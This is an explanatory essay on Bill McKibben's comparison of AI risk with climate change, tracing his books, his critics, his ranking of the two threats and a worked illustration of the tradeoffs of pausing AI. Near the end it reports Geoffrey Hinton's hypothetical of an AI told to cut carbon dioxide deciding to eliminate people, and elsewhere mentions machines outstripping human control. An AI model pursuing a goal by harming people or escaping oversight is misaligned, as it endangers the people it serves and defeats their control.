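# Bill McKibben's comparison of AI risk with climate change

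## Where did McKibben's comparison come from?

Bill McKibben is an American writer and climate activist. He has written about global warming since the 1980s. Since the early 2000s he has also written about technologies that could alter or surpass human beings, chiefly genetic engineering and artificial intelligence (AI). In *Falter* (2019) he presents climate change and these technologies as parallel threats. Most of the ideas behind that comparison appear in his earlier work, some in his first book.

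McKibben, born in 1960, edited Harvard's student newspaper and wrote for The New Yorker before moving to the Adirondack Mountains of New York State, according to The Nation's profile *Bill McKibben* (about 2008). There he wrote *The End of Nature* (1989), which many people regard as the first book on global warming for a general audience. He turned to organizing in the 2000s and co-founded 350.org, a climate campaign that has held more than 20,000 rallies and pressed institutions to sell their fossil fuel investments, according to Sierra's *Bill McKibben Talks About "Falter"* (2019). He later founded Third Act, which organizes Americans over sixty, and writes the newsletter The Crucial Years.

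### The end of nature, and a second end

In *The End of Nature* (1989), McKibben used the title phrase to mean the end of the idea that there is a world which people did not make and do not run. He compared older kinds of pollution to stabbing a man with toothpicks, which is painful but falls well short of the vital organs. A toxic dump spoils one place, but carbon dioxide spreads through the whole atmosphere and changes temperature and rainfall everywhere, including places where nobody has ever cut a tree.

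McKibben illustrates this with the woods behind his house. When someone runs a chain saw down the valley, the animals stay and most of the forest noises go on, but a walker loses the feeling of being somewhere separate. He writes that once people have changed the climate, that saw is always running. A reviewer for The New York Review of Books singled out the lines that state the book's main complaint: "Nature's independence is its meaning; without it there is nothing but us."

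McKibben thought the loss of the idea was worse than the effects forecast at the time, which were three to eight degrees Fahrenheit of warming once carbon dioxide doubled and a sea at least a meter higher. His complaint would still hold if those forecasts had turned out too high, because it depends only on people having altered the weather at all.

Critics thought he had defined nature too conveniently. One pointed out that blue-green algae had transformed the atmosphere by filling it with oxygen long before people changed it. Another argued that a species blindly pursuing its own interests is about as natural as anything gets, so stopping global warming would be the true end of nature, and a welcome one. The profile writer at The Nation, who reports both objections, replies that McKibben had made clear that he was writing about a historical human idea. That reply seems fair, but it also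 narrows the loss, since someone who never went to the woods to get away from other people may not feel it.

McKibben's 1989 book already discusses genetic engineering, as what comes after warming. Having heated the planet by accident, people could respond by wanting less, or they could try to keep living as before by managing the planet more closely, with trees and animals engineered for the new conditions. McKibben calls the second course defiance. He says engineered organisms would bring "the second end of nature", in which, as The New York Review of Books reports, a rabbit would amount to a few lines of code. Most of his examples are plants and animals, and the most extreme are people designed to eat wood or live in outer space.

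McKibben drew a contrast here that he would use again. People had changed the atmosphere without meaning to, but they would have to redesign living things on purpose, so they could still decline. "Of course we can splice genes," he wrote. "But can we not splice genes?" He conceded that declining would mean giving up genetic engineering's benefits for the sick. But he argued that although beavers can build dams, only humans can choose to limit themselves.

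### From rabbits to children

*Enough* (2003) applies the same reasoning to human beings. Its main target is germline engineering, changing an embryo's genes in a way that all of the resulting person's descendants inherit. Somatic gene therapy treats an existing patient, whose descendants do not inherit the change.

McKibben begins by describing how modern life has weakened church, village, family and the natural world, which once gave people a setting in which their lives made sense. Individuals can still find meaning in their own choices and effort, but he argues that germline engineering would undermine that too. In an excerpt from *Enough* on his website, he imagines a sixteen-year-old girl who is unaccountably happy. She cannot tell whether she is falling in love or whether a gene her parents bought is raising her serotonin. Elsewhere in the book, McKibben, a keen runner, says that running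 would have lost its meaning for him if his parents had engineered him for speed. In both examples, the harm comes from engineering that works as intended.

McKibben also has more familiar worries. Rich parents would buy genetic enhancements for their children first, making class divisions biological, and each new group of children would outclass those born a few years earlier.

Even sympathetic readers criticized the argument about meaning. Talbott (2003), in *Me and My Double Helixes*, agreed that the genetic engineers were promising disaster but thought McKibben had defeated his own case. Talbott argued that if a purchased gene makes a child a robot, so does an inherited one, because the child can't rebel against the proteins that either gene produces. Chessa (2004), reviewing *Enough* for the Journal of Medical Ethics, argued similarly that people already know that genes shape them and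 do not seem to suffer much from knowing it.

McKibben's better argument is that someone else chooses the child's genes and the child cannot undo the choice. In *Design-a-kid*, an essay for The Christian Century, McKibben (2003) compares genetic engineering to parents drugging a child from birth, except that a person can stop taking Prozac. Chessa thought McKibben's book never systematically explained why deliberate design should be worse than the ordinary genetic lottery.

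The dispute matters for the later comparison because this part of McKibben's case applies only to technology inside the person. A robot that outruns a runner doesn't change the runner's legs or motives. McKibben needed a different argument about machines, and he began one in *Enough*. In a passage quoted in Gunning's (2003) review of the book, he writes that robotics engineers are "hard at work making sure we'll be surpassed" and asks what the point of enhancing people would then be.

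Machines take up much less of the book than genes do. *Germline Warfare*, a review in The Nation, calls germline engineering the leading thread and puts robots and nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) alongside it. The novelist Margaret Atwood, in a June 2003 review for The New York Review of Books, sorts the technologies into gene splicing, nanotechnology and the merging of people with machines, and says AI gets "a look-in". Chessa's one-line description of the book's subject doesn't mention AI. Twenty years later, in *Regular Old Intelligence is Sufficient*, McKibben recalled it as a book about his fears of AI "and its companion technologies", but its first readers didn't see AI as its main subject.

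McKibben sets the limit of "enough" at genetic changes that can be inherited. In a 2003 Salon interview, *Human beings, as currently constituted, are good enough*, he accepted carefully regulated somatic therapy and the screening of embryos for diseases as serious as cystic fibrosis. He rejected engineering an embryo against an illness it might develop later, such as diabetes, the interviewer's example. In *Design-a-kid*, he was also willing to let stem-cell research go ahead if safeguards kept anyone from growing a cloned embryo into a child. Chessa notes that McKibben admits there is no sharp boundary between screening for disease and screening for traits that are merely below average.

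### What climate change had to do with it

Climate change plays little part in *Enough*, judging by its reviews. Atwood, Chessa, Talbott and The Nation's reviewer report no argument about it, and Talbott lists the reshaped natural world as just one of several contexts that people have already lost. McKibben made the comparison in shorter pieces written around the book.

McKibben (2002), in *Why Environmentalists Should Be Concerned*, told readers of World Watch magazine that human genetic engineering might become "the single greatest battle environmentalists have ever fought". As part of his argument, he asked what a crash course in human breeding would lead to, given that internal combustion had led to global warming a century later. He expected the side effects to fall on the weakest and poorest. He used climate change only as a warning about unforeseen harm, and the same argument could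 be made against almost any powerful technology that people adopt in a hurry.

He was more specific in the 2003 interview with Salon, where he described himself as drawn to "threshold issues", in which everything is different once people pass a certain point. He named nuclear weapons, climate change and germline engineering, in that order. He had already used the word "threshold" in his first book. The host of a radio interview, Focus' *The End of Nature*, read out a line from it in which McKibben says that people have stepped over a threshold without recognizing it.

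Salon's interviewer then asked how a public that had done so little about warming could be expected to act on human genetic engineering. McKibben thought the two dangers were similar in size, but that genetic engineering was the easier problem because "we haven't done it yet". Dealing with climate change meant rewriting the whole basis of the economy, while nobody's livelihood yet depended on engineered children. This difference gave him some hope.

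### Whether people can refuse

Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, made a similar demand three years before *Enough*. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in Wired in April 2000, Joy argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened human survival, and called for relinquishment, or choosing not to develop a technology that one is able to develop. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) replied in *Promise and Peril* that such advances were inevitable and needed ethical guidelines and oversight instead.

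McKibben sided with Joy, and in *Enough* and the essays around it he tried to explain why refusal is possible. The enthusiasts he quotes say that human beings push forward by nature. McKibben agrees that people feel this drive, but says that beavers do too. In *Design-a-kid* he writes that if someone pulls a couple of logs out of a beaver dam, the sound of running water will bring the animals out within minutes to plug the gap. People also build dams, but they sometimes decide against one. The conservationist David Brower helped keep a dam out of the Grand Canyon, and in 1999 the US interior secretary set off the demolition of a working hydroelectric dam in Maine to let fish through. McKibben finds the same capacity to refuse in religion, citing the Sabbath and Jesus's refusal to turn stones into bread.

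The book also gives examples of whole societies saying no. Chessa lists the Amish, China's halt to sea trade in 1424 and Japan's ban on gunpowder weapons in the early 1600s. *Please, sir, could I have less?*, a review in The Christian Science Monitor, reports McKibben's admission that only authoritarian governments have had much success at this, and the Amish decide only for themselves, so these examples are awkward. The dams are better evidence for a democracy, but each was one decision about one river. A ban on germline engineering would have to hold in clinics all over the world, and a few defectors could set off the competition between parents that McKibben fears.

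He was also vague about who would do the refusing and whom they would oppose. He told Salon that he had no wish to promote alliances with social conservatives, but the next month, in The Christian Century, he wrote approvingly of environmentalists and feminists who had joined with "certain conservatives" against designer babies. The reviewer for The Nation saw a larger gap in that McKibben wanted to change hearts and minds but named no economic interest or institution as particularly responsible, although companies were already patenting life forms and universities were growing closer to business.

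### Climate takes over

By 2008 McKibben was heavily involved in climate organizing, and he no longer included the other technologies in his account of the threshold. In *The challenge to environmentalism*, an essay for the journal Daedalus, McKibben (2008) starts from the principle that quantity can change quality. The atom bomb was in one sense a bigger version of older weapons, yet it upset the whole way people had thought about war. He argues that climate change does the same to people's relationship with the natural world, because it shows that humans can alter the whole planet.

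McKibben concluded that the environmental movement was too small for the job. Its organizations had saved watersheds, created national parks and got catalytic converters into cars, but global warming required them to end the economy's dependence on fossil fuels within a decade or two. He therefore expected the environment to go from being one issue among many to being the standard by which people judge everything else, as economic growth had been for two centuries.

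He also expected environmentalists to care more about community and somewhat less about wilderness. He argued that people in rich countries had looked for meaning in consumption, which was driving the crisis and no longer satisfied them much. His example is the farmers' market, where the average shopper has ten times as many conversations as in a supermarket. The concern with limits and meaning also appears in *Enough*, as does the bomb at the head of the list. But McKibben doesn't mention genes, robots or AI in the essay.

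McKibben had most of the parts of the comparison a decade before *Falter*. He had the idea of a threshold, the claim that a technology can empty life of meaning even when it works, and the belief that restraint is the distinctive human gift. He had also noticed that people could still leave their genes alone, whereas it was too late to do the same with the climate. But AI was a side subject, and he had not yet said who was driving both changes or why they belonged in one story. In 2019 he told Sierra that *Enough* had started him thinking along these lines, and that the gene-editing tool CRISPR had since made a once-distant prospect "part of the landscape".

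## What do AI and climate change have in common, in his view?

In *Falter*, McKibben writes about climate change alongside the new technologies because he thinks each could end what he calls the human game, meaning everything that people do together. He also names the people he holds responsible for both.

### The human game

In the book's opening pages, published online as Macmillan's *An Opening Note on Hope*, McKibben counts commerce, religion, sport, dinner, love and Instagram as parts of the game. He illustrates the game with the dullest object he can think of, an asphalt roof shingle. Making one takes oil drillers, refineries, limestone quarries, railways and a standards body that publishes a directive on shingles. He wants readers to notice how intricate ordinary life is and how stable it has been.

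He calls it a game because it has no goal outside itself. It goes well when it creates more dignity for the players, which he measures by things like enough food, freedom from fear and useful work. He says the game has two "logical imperatives", to keep it going and to keep it human. Climate change mainly threatens to end the game, while genetic engineering and AI mainly threaten to make it less human.

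The economist Herman Daly (2019), in *Book review*, admired *Falter* but pointed out that wanting the game to continue is an ethical judgment, since nothing in logic rules out extinction. Scranton (2019), in *No Happy Ending*, complained that a game with no rules and no end makes no sense. Both are right about the wording, but McKibben could drop the metaphor and the word "logical" without losing much. His demand that the players stay human is harder to defend. He writes that the game makes no sense otherwise, which won't persuade anyone who would welcome altered descendants.

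According to Outside's review, *Bill McKibben's 'Falter' Shows Why We're Failing Earth*, the book has four parts. McKibben begins with the game and the damage to the planet, then covers the power of the very rich, AI and gene editing, and resistance. Much of his case for linking the environmental and technological threats depends on the part about the rich.

### Stability, power and ideology

McKibben's simplest parallel is that people took for granted two things that turned out to be fragile. In an October 2019 interview with The Intercept, *Bill McKibben on How Climate Crises and New Technologies Will Change What…*, he said that people had assumed the planet was stable and had "likewise taken for granted the stability of the human species". His examples of instability were oceans 30 percent more acidic and the loss of half the Arctic's summer ice for the planet, and, for the species, the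 twins in China whose genes a doctor had reportedly edited when they were embryos.

AI fits this parallel less well. In Scientific American's *Environmental Thinker Bill McKibben Sounds Warning on Technology* (2019), McKibben claims that AI will supplant human beings "as the measure of meaning in the world". That would change people's standing, but it could happen without any change in human nature.

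He also told Sierra that climate change and the new technologies both put "too much power in human hands". In *Falter* he calls this leverage. When Rome fell, the Maya and the Chinese carried on, and no Roman emperor could have changed the chemistry of the oceans. McKibben compares earlier collapses to losing a ball at pinball and getting another. He thinks people are now tilting the whole machine. Very few people make the decisions, among them oil executives in Houston and technology moguls in Silicon Valley and Shanghai, and their money also sways politics.

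"Power" here means both what humanity can do to the world and what a few people can do to everyone else. McKibben also told Heim (2019), in *Why climate activist Bill McKibben is concerned about AI and genetic engineering*, that machines programmed to keep improving would soon outstrip people's ability to control them, which would leave humans with too little power. The two worries are compatible if the danger is that a few people can start something that nobody can stop, and this is probably the best reading of "leverage".

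McKibben's most distinctive claim of the three is about ideology. He thinks the Silicon Valley figures with the most extreme hopes for AI and genetic engineering share with the fossil fuel industry a belief that nobody should question the powerful or get in the way of business. He told The Intercept that these figures were "hip versions of the Koch brothers", the industrialists who funded libertarian causes. In *Falter* he traces this outlook to the novelist Ayn Rand, whose admirers include Reagan-era officials and technology founders. He told Heim that the timing "couldn't have been worse", because the public learned about global warming in the 1980s, just as politicians such as Ronald Reagan were persuading people to distrust collective action.

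Clayville (2019), in *Unrigging the human game*, found this history one of the most novel things in the book. Clayville also reports that McKibben sees a psychological link between AI and biotechnology, a drive to escape death at the extremes of both. McKibben's example for Heim was Ray Kurzweil, who had argued against relinquishment in 2000. Kurzweil, by then a director of engineering at Google, was taking about 110 pills a day, hoping to live until he could download his mind.

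The history names the kind of culprits that The Nation's reviewer had found lacking in *Enough*, but it only partly explains what is driving both threats. Rand's influence in Washington doesn't explain the moguls in Shanghai or the doctor in China, and state-owned companies produce much of the world's oil and coal. In September 2026 the leaders of the AI industry also backed some kind of slowdown. McKibben (2026), in *The Two Horsemen, Riding in Formation*, noted that fossil fuel leaders had never done so in forty years of the climate fight, which suggests that the two industries' outlooks are less alike than he had thought.

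The claim holds up better in a looser form: a few very rich people are making these changes without asking anyone else. McKibben now relies on this version more. In the same essay he calls AI something "forced on us by some of the richest people on earth". *Two Men* (McKibben, 2026) contrasts the farmer and writer Wendell Berry, who had just died, with Elon Musk, who had proposed controlling the Earth's temperature with a swarm of satellites. McKibben saw in the proposal a wish for control by "the few to the many", with no attention to context.

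### How AI could do harm by working

McKibben told The Intercept that he worried less about AI getting out of hand than about its "assault on human meaning and purpose". In *A human environmentalism*, McKibben (2026) argues that human beings are defined by their limits and their struggles against them. In his view, the creators of AI promise, in effect, to remove those limits, and if they succeed, they will take away much of the meaning of being human. The harm therefore doesn't depend on a malfunction, and McKibben had made the same point to Scientific American in 2019.

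His evidence for the starting point is mostly about what people enjoy. In his 2023 essay on AI, McKibben writes that people lose themselves in art or chess when they are working at the limit of their ability, however modest it is. Asking an image generator for a drawing skips the struggle and so most of the pleasure. A marathon runner who only wanted to cover the distance quickly "could just drive a car". Death is the largest limit, and McKibben told the journalist Shannan Lenke Stoll that people developed religion and art partly to cope with knowing they will die. He added that people in a "frictionless utopia" would not need art.

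In October 2026 he chose the most trivial example he could think of, chatbots that were producing imitation New Yorker cartoons and adding the signatures of real cartoonists. Jason Adam Katzenstein, who draws for the magazine, saw this as an attack on labor, an attempt to make cartoonists obsolete because they "cost money and take time". McKibben, a former New Yorker writer who knew many of the cartoonists, agreed, but he thought the deeper loss was that something other than people was taking over a small and delightful human activity. He added that "the point is the doing" when he writes letters, even though software would let him produce more of them.

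McKibben gives a stronger example in the same essay, quoting a joint letter in which prominent mathematicians protest the use of AI to solve their field's problems. They argue that years of training produce understanding and new questions as well as answers, and that AI systems can increasingly deliver the answers without the other two. The mathematicians can therefore name something specific that might disappear, and it matters even to people who have never enjoyed doing mathematics.

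McKibben uses an example from genetics to explain how people could become obsolete. He asked Heim to imagine parents who pay to improve their first child's genes and return to the clinic four or five years later. By then they have more money and the technology is better, so their second child gets more muscle and a few more IQ points. The first child is now "an outdated model, like an iPhone 6". In *Falter* he extends the idea to everyone, calling AI and robots a "replacement technology" and suggesting that they may replace people.

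McKibben's marathon example partly works against him. People still run marathons more than a century after cars outpaced them, because a car doesn't change what a runner can do and the organizers keep cars off the course. A faster machine spoils an activity only if it pushes people out of it. Cartoonists can still draw for pleasure, but they can't make a living at it if editors stop paying them, and a young mathematician may find that a machine has already solved the problem that would have made their career. So McKibben's argument is more convincing about work that other people need than about hobbies.

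### Two kinds of limit

McKibben talks about "limits" in both climate change and AI, but the word means something different in each case. The planet's limits are physical. Carbon dioxide warms the atmosphere whatever anyone thinks, and scientists can measure the warming. The human limits are effort, mortality and finite ability. He claims they make life worth living, which climate measurements can't support. When Scientific American asked whether he was being alarmist about AI and genetic engineering, he replied that people had said the same about climate change for years. He was right about warming, but that is only weak evidence that he is right about the value of struggle.

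McKibben does not value every human limit. He described to Heim a village in Ghana that had just got solar power, where the elders proudly handed him bottles of cold water. Doctors in such places used to deliver babies with a flashlight between their teeth, but now they have electric light. McKibben called this a "water-into-wine miracle". He has also admitted that he enjoys some hardships because he chose them. In an essay that The Nation quotes, he wrote "I consume inconvenience" and said it fed his sense of superiority.

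McKibben needs a way to tell which limits are worth keeping. The marathon example suggests asking whether people do the thing for its own sake. Delivering babies by flashlight fails that test, because nobody does it for the challenge. But much of what AI's supporters promise fails it too, including new medicines, since patients want the result and don't mind how it arrives. McKibben addressed that case in 2023, when he discussed using AI to work out protein structures. He accepted that some people might die waiting for drugs if scientists worked more slowly, but he justified the delay by the risk of extinction, without appealing to the loss of meaning.

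Another weakness of the comparison is that warming is a side effect of burning fossil fuels, while McKibben's deepest objection to AI is to its purpose. He told Scientific American that fossil fuels "did amazing things for us" until people burned so much that they caused damage. People wanted the energy, and they can get it from solar panels and wind turbines instead. No cleaner or safer substitute for AI would satisfy him. *We Need a Human Environmentalism to Fight AI's Assault on Meaning* (McKibben, 2026), a reprint of his October essay, presents a choice between making technology serve humanity and putting it "in a box".

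He also objects to AI's side effects. In September 2026 he cited a forecast that data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI, would burn an extra 15 billion cubic feet of natural gas a day by 2035, more than all but four countries use now. Burning that gas would worsen climate change itself. Running every data center on solar power would solve that problem but would not help the cartoonists.

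McKibben's best answer comes from *The End of Nature*, where he already complained about lost meaning as well as physical damage. He draws the connection himself in the October essay, saying that AI brings him the same sadness he felt about nature in 1989. But he adds that this sadness is "not the main reason to fight climate change"; the main reason is the deaths and destruction. His main objection to AI therefore resembles his secondary objection to warming. The two complaints are also in tension, because in 1989 he mourned a world with nothing in it but people, and now he mourns that something other than people is taking over. He could reply that AI is also a human product, and encloses people even further in a world of their own making.

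When the two kinds of limit are distinguished, the strongest part of the parallel is political. In both cases, a few people are making changes that affect everyone and may be impossible to reverse. That complaint doesn't depend on any theory of meaning, but it would lose much of its force if voters chose to go ahead with AI, though McKibben would presumably still object.

### Replies to the case for limits

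In *Enough Already*, his review of *Enough* for Reason, Ronald Bailey denied that voters should decide such things. He argued that individuals use technologies to build the lives they want, and that people who dislike a technology can refuse it, as the Amish do. Climate change is a counterexample, because nobody can avoid its effects by opting out. AI falls somewhere in between, since cartoonists who refuse to use a chatbot still have to compete with one. But societies have usually accepted that kind of competition, so McKibben's argument also depends on his claim that AI is unlike earlier inventions and could replace people almost everywhere.

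Bailey had an equally good reply about struggle, which was that climbers already use ropes and pitons without spoiling the climb, and that a genetically enhanced climber would look for harder rocks. McKibben seemed to concede this in 2023, when he said that people need only be at the limit of whatever ability they have. But AI, unlike a rope, can do the whole task, so a person who asks it for a finished drawing isn't drawing at all. Bailey's reply is therefore better against the case in *Enough* than against what McKibben now says about AI.

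*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) counted McKibben among the "bioconservatives" who oppose using technology to modify human nature. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, wrote that nature's gifts are "sometimes poisoned" and that people are wise to refuse some of them, such as cancer, malaria and dementia. He distinguished two meanings of dignity, a basic right to respect and a kind of personal excellence, and argued that people enhanced far beyond present abilities could have both. He also argued that this need not reduce respect for anyone else, since he saw no sign that others lost moral status when Western societies gave it in full to women and to men without property.

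This is a serious problem for *Falter*, because McKibben judges the human game by dignity. If enhanced people can have dignity, the game could go well without remaining human in his sense. McKibben's best reply is the outdated child, whom the law might still treat as an equal while employers and classmates did not. He counts useful work as part of dignity. Bostrom accepted that discrimination could become serious but wanted social remedies instead of bans. Bostrom's defense also applies much better to enhanced people than to machines. He wrote that anyone programming a superintelligent AI should have to make a strong case that launching it would be safer than the alternative.

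Other critics doubted that the parts of *Falter* belong together. Outside's reviewer found it at times "a wild, loosely connected ride" but praised McKibben's ability to link distant topics. Scranton called the book rambling and its treatment of the threats shallow. Trembath (2020), of the Breakthrough Institute, which favors technological solutions to environmental problems, objected that McKibben had turned climate change into a total human failure that includes greed, hubris and social breakdown. Trembath argued that people would make more progress by separating their problems and working on each one.

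The reviewer for the Vermont newspaper Seven Days disagreed and thought linking these dangers was McKibben's greatest contribution. Daly gave the fullest defense of the link, drawing on C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*. Lewis argued that once humanity's apparent power over nature extends to remaking human beings, it becomes the power of some people over others. For Daly, McKibben had spent his career trying to save the board on which people play, and was now trying to save the players as well. That makes it coherent to care about both. But Trembath's objection about solutions still seems right, since the measures that cut emissions mostly don't affect gene editing or AI.

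Ted Nordhaus, a founder of the Breakthrough Institute, criticized McKibben's view of physical limits in *How Bill McKibben Lost the Plot* (The New Atlantis, 2025), a review of McKibben's book on solar power. Nordhaus wrote that recent crises had reminded the world that cheap, reliable energy was "the lifeblood of all modern economies", and that even McKibben was now trying to pass as an advocate of abundance. McKibben argues that solar power can provide abundance without warming. Nordhaus disputes this because solar panels need backup from batteries or other power plants, whose cost cancels much of the saving.

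If solar power is as cheap as McKibben says, people can stay within the planet's limits by building better machines, and they won't have to want much less. Climate change would then be a poor example of the restraint he wants from the people building AI.

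## Which threat does he think is more urgent?

Since *Falter*, McKibben has put climate change first whenever he has ranked it against AI. Over the same years he has become more opposed to AI, which he saw as a distant worry in 2019 and wanted to shut down by 2023.

### Climate first, in 2019

In *Bill McKibben on how humans’ disconnection from nature is harming the environment* (Los Angeles Times, 2019), an interviewer asked whether writing about AI and gene editing might divert attention from a more imminent danger. McKibben replied that the new technologies felt "more peripheral" because they were not as far along. He compared warning people about them to warning people about the climate in 1989, when they couldn't yet see it changing. He said that if he were president, he would have to deal with climate change right away, because the years in which anyone had "effective leverage" over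 it were "in the single digits".

That October, he gave The Intercept a second reason, saying climate change "could make everything else moot". An AI that killed everyone would make climate change moot too, so the argument favors climate only if a climate disaster is more likely or will come sooner. That was a reasonable assumption in 2019. McKibben told the news program Democracy Now! that scientists expected machines able to outthink people in the next 10, 20 or 30 years.

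AI wasn't clearly his main worry even among the new technologies. When *Sierra* asked which dangers people were ignoring, he named the gene-edited twins in China as one of the most immediate. The AI he feared did not exist yet. On *Democracy Now!* he talked about gene editing at length before the host prompted him, "Artificial intelligence?" The Center for Genetics and Society's *Climate Crisis, Designer Babies, Our Common Future* (2019) records him pairing the climate with germline engineering at an October event in Berkeley with the civil rights scholar john a. powell. He wanted people to discuss germline engineering "before, not after we've turned the world upside down".

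### The "other possible apocalypse"

In March 2023, after several companies had released chatbots, McKibben took "a day off from fretting about the thermometer" to write about what he called "the other possible apocalypse". He didn't say which was worse. He backed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. He went further than the letter and spoke of "trying to shut down this technology before it does deep damage".

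In the same essay, McKibben rejected the argument that AI should be developed quickly to help with the climate. He wrote that engineers had already made solar power, wind power and batteries cheap, but that people lacked the compassion to install them quickly.

His view of the extinction risk from AI changed more than his ranking of the threats. In 2019, when the loss of meaning troubled him more, he told The Intercept that fears of AI getting out of hand "may or may not be real". He also asked Heim why anyone expected such machines to "have our best interests at heart", so he hadn't dismissed the danger. But his example was a Microsoft chatbot that had picked up racism and misogyny from its users, a far less serious harm than human extinction.

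By 2023 McKibben was treating the builders' own fears as a reason to stop. Citing the journalist Ezra Klein, he wrote that ten percent of the people inventing these systems "think they might extinguish the human species". That figure is the share of builders who held this fear, and he didn't say how likely they thought extinction was. In September 2026 he quoted a scientist at the AI company Anthropic who put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent, and added that this "seems like kind of a big deal".

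Three weeks later McKibben called the greenhouse effect "by far the biggest threat" the world has faced, and in the next paragraph listed reasons to "pull the plug" on AI "to the extent we still can". He wrote that serious people were convinced AI had a "non-trivial chance" of killing most or all of humanity. He still offered no odds of his own, but he drew a different conclusion from other people's. In 2019 the uncertainty had let him move on to the question of meaning, but now he wrote that "anything that realistically threatens the deaths of billions should be unconscionable".

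Even so, he gave extinction only part of one paragraph, alongside pollution and lost jobs, and most of the essay is about meaning. He called the essay "a digression of sorts" that he wouldn't often repeat. By late November he was writing about the climate again, in *Switch to the Sun* (McKibben, 2026). He expected that, at the present pace, the world would run mostly on sun, wind and batteries in forty years, but warned that by then it would be "a broken planet".

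### Is waiting "mathematically sound"?

McKibben comes closest to a calculation in the 2023 essay, where he argued that new drugs could wait. Even if scientists without AI took "a generation or two" to work out the structures of all the proteins, he wrote, "erring on the side of avoiding extinction seems mathematically sound". He gave no numbers, so the ones below are only illustrations.

Suppose that delay lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point. With 8 billion people alive, that saves 80 million lives on average. Suppose also that AI would prevent 3 million deaths a year. The delay then costs 3 million lives for every year it lasts, and the two sides are equal after about 27 years:

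break-even delay in years = (people alive × cut in extinction risk) ÷ deaths AI would prevent each year

With these numbers, waiting one generation is about right and waiting two is too long. But small changes to the inputs change the answer a lot.

| Cut in extinction risk | Deaths AI would prevent each year | Break-even delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 3 million | under 3 years |
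| 1 percentage point | 3 million | about 27 years |
| 10 percentage points | 3 million | about 267 years |
| 1 percentage point | 62 million | about 16 months |
| 10 percentage points | 62 million | about 13 years |

The 62 million in the last two rows is roughly the number of people who die in a year. Those rows describe an AI that prevents nearly all deaths, a far bigger benefit than the faster drug development McKibben had in mind.

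How much a delay reduces the risk depends on what people do with it. A pause in which nobody makes AI safer only postpones the risk, and the people who die waiting die for nothing. But McKibben seems to mean doing without AI while human scientists catch up, which would remove the whole risk for as long as it lasted. His protein example is a poor one, because software that predicts protein structures is a specialized tool. The pause he supported covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, so the world could have had that software without those systems.

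The calculation also leaves out everyone not yet born. McKibben seems to count them, since he argues that the sun will last a few billion years and that people who avoid extinction have "all the time in the world". If, again as an illustration, another 100 billion people would otherwise be born, cutting the risk by one percentage point saves about 1.08 billion lives on average and justifies a delay of 360 years. If the future is long enough, almost any delay that lowers the risk is worth it.

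Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the opposite case by counting only people who are alive now. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, given that 170,000 people already die every day. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 years of life. Launching at once therefore raises life expectancy as long as

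(1 − chance of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

and this holds for any chance of extinction below about 97 percent. Most of that startling figure comes from the 1,400 years. If AI raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33 percent.

Bostrom then adds safety research to his model, which reduces the risk over time. The best delay is usually a single-digit number of years, and it is longest when the starting risk is very high and safety improves slowly. It is shorter if safety improves very fast, because a short wait is enough, or if safety barely improves, because waiting gains little. He favors developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full use. A six-month pause is therefore compatible with some versions of his model, but a pause of a generation or two would usually be much too long.

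The mathematician Olle Häggström called Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom limits his claim in a note to the online version, where he writes that the best timeline overall would depend on factors the paper leaves out. He also cites his own 2003 work showing that very long delays can be right once future people count. McKibben would also dispute the benefits Bostrom counts. He told Heim that people who never died "wouldn't be human in the sense that we've known it". The case for a long wait is therefore sound if future generations count or if AI's medical benefits are modest, but a long wait is a bad choice for someone who is seriously ill now and expects AI to find a cure.

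### People who put AI first

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, ranked the threats the other way in 2023. He had just quit Google's parent company so that he could speak freely, according to Reuters' *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'* (2023). Fortune (2023) reported him saying that he wouldn't like to "devalue climate change" but thought AI "might end up being more urgent". He is at least as worried now. In September 2026 he warned that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures, according to Ma's *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (2026). In November he told Kennedy that there was "a significant chance" of AI exterminating humanity (*‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, 2026).

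The clearest disagreement with McKibben is about timing. The newsletter writer Hopkins (2026), in *We Know How to Stop Climate Change and Won’t*, argues that oceans and ice sheets respond slowly, so "there is no version of 2027 where climate change ends civilization". AI has no such delay. The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman, in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI* (2026), compares Al Gore's famous graph of carbon dioxide with one from the research group METR, which shows that the coding tasks AI can complete grew from those taking a skilled human about 30 seconds in 2022 to those taking 12 hours in early 2026. Bregman finds the second graph scarier because it is much steeper. But METR's graph measures ability, and no known law relates AI's ability to damage the way physics relates carbon dioxide to warming.

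Hopkins judges urgency by how soon disaster will arrive, and McKibben by how long people have left to prevent it. AI may well bring disaster sooner, but that doesn't give people more time to act on the climate. McKibben told Sierra that climate change was "a timed test" and that if people didn't solve it soon, they never would. The oceans' slow response makes this worse, because warming continues long after the chance to stop it has passed. In November he cited new research that found a more than 90 percent probability that the major Atlantic currents were failing.

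Hopkins largely agrees with McKibben on probability. Warming is already being measured, while an AI catastrophe is a forecast, made mostly by people in the industry. Hopkins therefore says that the threat from AI is sooner but won't say that it is bigger. Hopkins identifies the Anthropic scientist behind the 10 percent figure as Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend.

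They also have different harms in mind. Hinton fears that an AI could remove people as a step toward some other goal. In his example, a moderately intelligent system told to reduce carbon dioxide might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people, though a really smart one would see that nobody meant that. Bregman worries most about power. Rulers have historically granted rights because they needed people's taxes, labor and military service, and the owners of AI might need none of these. This is close to McKibben's complaint about a few rich people deciding for everyone, but Bregman draws a different conclusion from it.

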